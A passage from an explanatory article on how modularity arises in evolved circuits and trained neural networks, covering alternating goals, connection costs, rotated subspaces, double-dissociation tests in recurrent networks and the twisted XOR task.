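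When the goal stayed the same, evolution mostly produced non-modular circuits, even though the goal consisted of two separate XOR subtasks. When the goal alternated between joining the two XORs with AND and joining them with OR, the circuits evolved a module for each XOR, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules after each switch. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) adds that even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules under a constant goal, because it acquires connections that cut across them and improve its score.

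Under a constant goal, circuits are rewarded only for their final answers, so computing the two XORs separately gives no advantage. Alternating goals favor circuits that evolution can adapt quickly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, and uses it to explain why evolution can be much faster under alternating goals than under a constant one.

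Later work found that modules can also evolve without alternating goals. Many of these studies use the *retina problem*, in which a neural network receives eight pixels and must recognise target patterns in the left and right halves. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that evolved networks for this problem tend to be non-modular, even though the two halves are independent. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) kept the goal constant but selected networks for low connection costs as well as performance. These networks became about as modular as the most modular networks evolved under alternating goals. When the goal changed between "left and right" and "left or right", they needed 12 generations to adapt instead of 222, according to *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022).

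A connection cost favours modules because it removes unneeded links, and the two halves of the retina need few links between them. On a control task that required information from all eight pixels, the networks were less modular. Another group, optimising the layout of computer chips, also found that connection costs lead to modularity.

Alternating between targets does not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks whose target kept alternating, and modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes had to follow the changing target. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes that modules can instead evolve when a gene network has to produce new activity patterns while preserving old ones, because modules make a change to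 one pattern less likely to spoil another.

### Units, rotations and linear maps

In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, a module is a group of gates. Trained neural networks often have no such groups, because most units respond to several tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that the tasks may still be separate in a less obvious way. They distinguish three levels of modularity:

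- At the *unit level*, the tasks use different units.
- At the *orthogonal level*, the tasks use different *subspaces*, or sets of directions in the space of activations. A rotation turns these directions into separate coordinates.
- At the *linear level*, separating the tasks may also require stretching or shearing the space. The map must be invertible, so that no information is lost.

Reordering units is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map, so a network that is modular at the unit level is also modular at the other two levels.

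The ReLU network for XOR with two hidden units, $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, shows what a rotation does. Rotating its activations by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

$$u = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $u$ | $v$ | $(3u - v)/\sqrt 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0 |

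Neither coordinate matches one of the original units, but the weighted sum in the last column equals the original $y$, so a linear readout still recovers $y$ exactly. The coordinate $u$ responds like an OR unit, although the network has no OR unit.

Grosse's network can be rotated in the same way. Its hidden units compute OR and AND, so after the rotation $u$ is proportional to XOR and $v$ is proportional to the number of active inputs. The output unit uses only $u$, because it subtracts AND from OR. The network needs both of its original hidden units, but after the rotation $v$ can be removed without changing the output.

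Such a rotation exists for every network with a single output, since we can always align one coordinate axis with the output weights. Finding one direction that fully determines the output therefore reveals little about how the network is organised, so a test of modularity needs at least two tasks.

Suppose one unit stores $a$, the answer to $x \oplus y$, and another stores $b$, the answer to $z \oplus w$, each coded as +1 or −1. Removing either unit harms only one task. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt 2$. If we remove $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$, the readout receives $(a-b)/2$ in place of $a$ and $(b-a)/2$ in place of $b$. Both are zero when the two answers agree, so both tasks lose their answer on half of the inputs. An experimenter who tested the rotated coordinates one at a time would miss the two modules unless they first rotated back to $a$ and $b$.

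If the units instead store $a+b$ and $b$, a linear map can recover $a$ by subtracting the second unit from the first, and we can then remove either answer without changing the other. No rotation allows this, because removing $b$ without changing $a$ requires removing the direction (1, 1), and removing $a$ without changing $b$ requires removing (1, 0). These directions are 45 degrees apart, whereas the coordinate axes after a rotation are always perpendicular. A rotation might still be good enough if the readout needs only the signs of $a$ and $b$.

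### Double dissociation in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists test for separate functions by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to part A harms only task A and damage to part B harms only task B. If only one of these results appears, the harmed task may simply be more fragile than the other.

Saha and colleagues applied this test to recurrent networks with 256 units. They trained a map to find a subspace for each task that contains enough information to perform it. They then ran the network on new trials and, at every time step, set one subspace to zero before letting the network continue. Their double-dissociation index is

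$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big).$$

The *selective* drops $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the accuracy each task loses without its own subspace, and the *collateral* drops $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the accuracy each loses without the other task's subspace. The index uses the smaller selective drop and the larger collateral drop, so a strong effect on one task cannot make up for a weak effect on the other.

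In one experiment, networks received noisy information about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which of the two they had to report.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The selective drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger collateral drop is 3.6 points, so these averages give an index of 0.278. The index can in theory reach 1, but guessing between two options is right half the time, so if removing a subspace reduces a network to guessing, the highest possible index here is about 0.37.

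The main experiment used networks that had each learned a set of 11 cognitive tasks introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2019. The researchers compared "Anti", in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with "DM1", in which it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh as their activation function and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative.

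| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the units varied at least three times as much on one task as on the other, and removing the right units was enough to produce a double dissociation. Only 30% of the tanh units were this specialised. The tanh index was 0.00 because removing units caused collateral damage at least as large as the smaller selective drop. A trained search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. Rotations and linear maps did much better, so the tanh networks separate the two tasks to some extent, but not by unit.

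A response counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be correct 20% of the time. If removing a subspace makes responses random, the index cannot exceed about 0.8. The softplus networks come close to this limit after a rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so their lower value for the linear map shows that the search did not always find the best solution.

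### Whether the map creates the separation

A sufficiently flexible map from hidden activity to new coordinates can sometimes produce a double dissociation in a network with no interesting modules. If a hidden layer feeds two separate outputs, the map can use the weighted sum each output receives as a coordinate. Removing either coordinate then changes only one answer. This works whenever the two outputs' weights are not proportional, however thoroughly the hidden units mix the tasks.

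The recurrent networks are a harder test, because both tasks use the same output units and the altered activations feed back into the network at the next step, so the separation has to hold throughout the computation. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate DM1 from two tasks that involve the same comparison of stimuli, one with an added delay between the stimuli and the other with an added cue about which stimuli to attend to. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is good evidence that the map cannot separate every pair of tasks.

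Two further controls used the motion and colour networks. The average index was 0.261 for the properly trained maps, 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers, and 0.0009 for maps with random orientations but the same amount of stretching. Flexibility alone is therefore not enough to produce the higher index, but these controls are easier to pass because neither kind of control map had useful information about the tasks. The paper reports neither control for the networks with 11 tasks.

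The comparison between levels is also slightly biased towards linear maps. Each linear map started from a trained rotation and was then trained further, and the index of 0.47 is the best result across several subspace sizes and limits on stretching. Part of the gap between this and the rotation's 0.37 may therefore come from the longer search.

Even a genuine double dissociation does not show that the tasks use different algorithms. If a network ran a separate copy of the same computation for each task, along different directions, removing one copy would harm only one task. The index measures only whether the tasks can be disrupted separately.

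The division was also incomplete. In the motion and colour networks, removing all activity outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. Some of the computation was therefore shared, or at least depended on activity mapped to neither task.

These networks again show that a direction can predict a signal without being necessary for the task. The researchers used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and it accounted for 77% of the signal's variance. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For motion and colour, the index levelled off only once each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions. Removing single directions did far more damage in Oskin's language model, so one direction may be enough for some features and not for others.

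Saha and colleagues also looked in pretrained models for separate subspaces for content and style in images, and for meaning and syntax in sentences. In the vision model Swin-Base, they compared how often an image's nearest neighbours shared its style in the style subspace with how often they did in the content subspace. The ratio was 1.1 when they could only reorder units, 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The pattern was similar in most other vision models but weak in the ResNet family, and the language models also showed little separation by unit.

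The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the researchers only searched for similar images and sentences within each subspace. Like a linear probe, this shows that a linear map can extract the information, but not that the model would lose one ability and keep the other if the subspace were removed. The researchers name such a test as a next step.

### The case for looking at single units

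Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that single units can still reveal a great deal when some constraint pushes the network to align its computations with them. One such constraint is that a biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and uses energy to fire.

Suppose two independent variables $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If each has its own unit, the sum of the squared activations averages 1. After a 45-degree rotation, one activation becomes $(a-b)/\sqrt 2$, which is negative when only $b$ is on. Adding $1/\sqrt 2$ keeps it from going negative but raises the average sum to 1.5, so separate units need less activation. If $b$ never occurred without $a$, no shift would be necessary and both versions would have the same average sum, so the advantage of separate units also depends on which combinations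 occur. The extra activation needed to avoid negative values may help explain why softplus networks, whose units cannot be negative, had more specialised units than tanh networks.

Whittington and Dorrell's clearest example is the *twisted XOR* task from *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025). It has four inputs with three coordinates each. The first two coordinates form an XOR problem with the answers swapped, and the third separates the two classes by $2\Delta$. A ReLU network without biases can solve the task in two ways.

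| Input | Answer | Active unit in the linear solution | Active unit in the XOR solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, \Delta)$ | 1 | 1 | A |
| $(1, -1, -\Delta)$ | −1 | 2 | B |
| $(-1, 1, -\Delta)$ | −1 | 2 | C |
| $(-1, -1, \Delta)$ | 1 | 1 | D |

The linear solution uses only the third coordinate and needs two kinds of units, one for each class. The XOR solution has one kind of unit for each input, like the four groups in Brutzkus and Globerson's networks. Both give the right answers, but checking which inputs activate a unit shows which one the network has learned.

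Any positive $\Delta$ makes the task linearly separable, yet Jarvis and colleagues found that networks with 128 hidden units learned the XOR solution when $\Delta$ was below about 0.82. They explain this as a race between the two solutions. Early in training, units grow at a rate that depends on the sum of the inputs they respond to, divided by the number of inputs in the data set. For the first class, the first two coordinates cancel, leaving a signal of $2\Delta/4 = \Delta/2$. A unit that responds to only one input avoids this cancellation and has a signal of $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two signals are equal when

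$$\frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2}}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82.$$

Whittington and Dorrell arrive at the same value without considering learning speed. They calculate the smallest sum of squared weights that each solution needs, which is $4/\Delta$ for the linear solution and $8/\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ for the XOR solution. The two methods agree because each sum equals 2 divided by the corresponding learning signal, so the solution that is faster to learn always has the smaller weights.

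The example is good evidence that single units can be informative, but other methods also work here. In the linear solution, two inputs of the same class produce identical hidden activations, while in the XOR solution all four inputs produce different ones. Rotating the activations would hide the units' tuning but not this difference, because rotation preserves the distances between activations.

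It is even possible to tell the solutions apart without looking inside the network. Give it the new input $(1, 1, -\Delta)$, which combines the first two coordinates of one class with the third coordinate of the other. The linear solution outputs −1. The XOR solution outputs

$$\frac{2 - 3\Delta^2}{2 + \Delta^2},$$

which is positive for every $\Delta$ below $\sqrt{2/3}$, exactly the range in which networks learn this solution. Whittington and Dorrell themselves say that single neurons are not the only way to succeed, and recommend them as an additional constraint on explanations.

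Clear tuning does not guarantee one module per subtask either. Jarvis and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to name the properties of objects in three contexts, where some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Each context-specific group of units was active in two of the three contexts and contributed to the outputs for all three, while other groups cancelled the resulting errors. Sharing units this way sped up learning, and the tendency was stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers. The groups had a regular structure, but removing one would disrupt the cancellation in both contexts where it was active.
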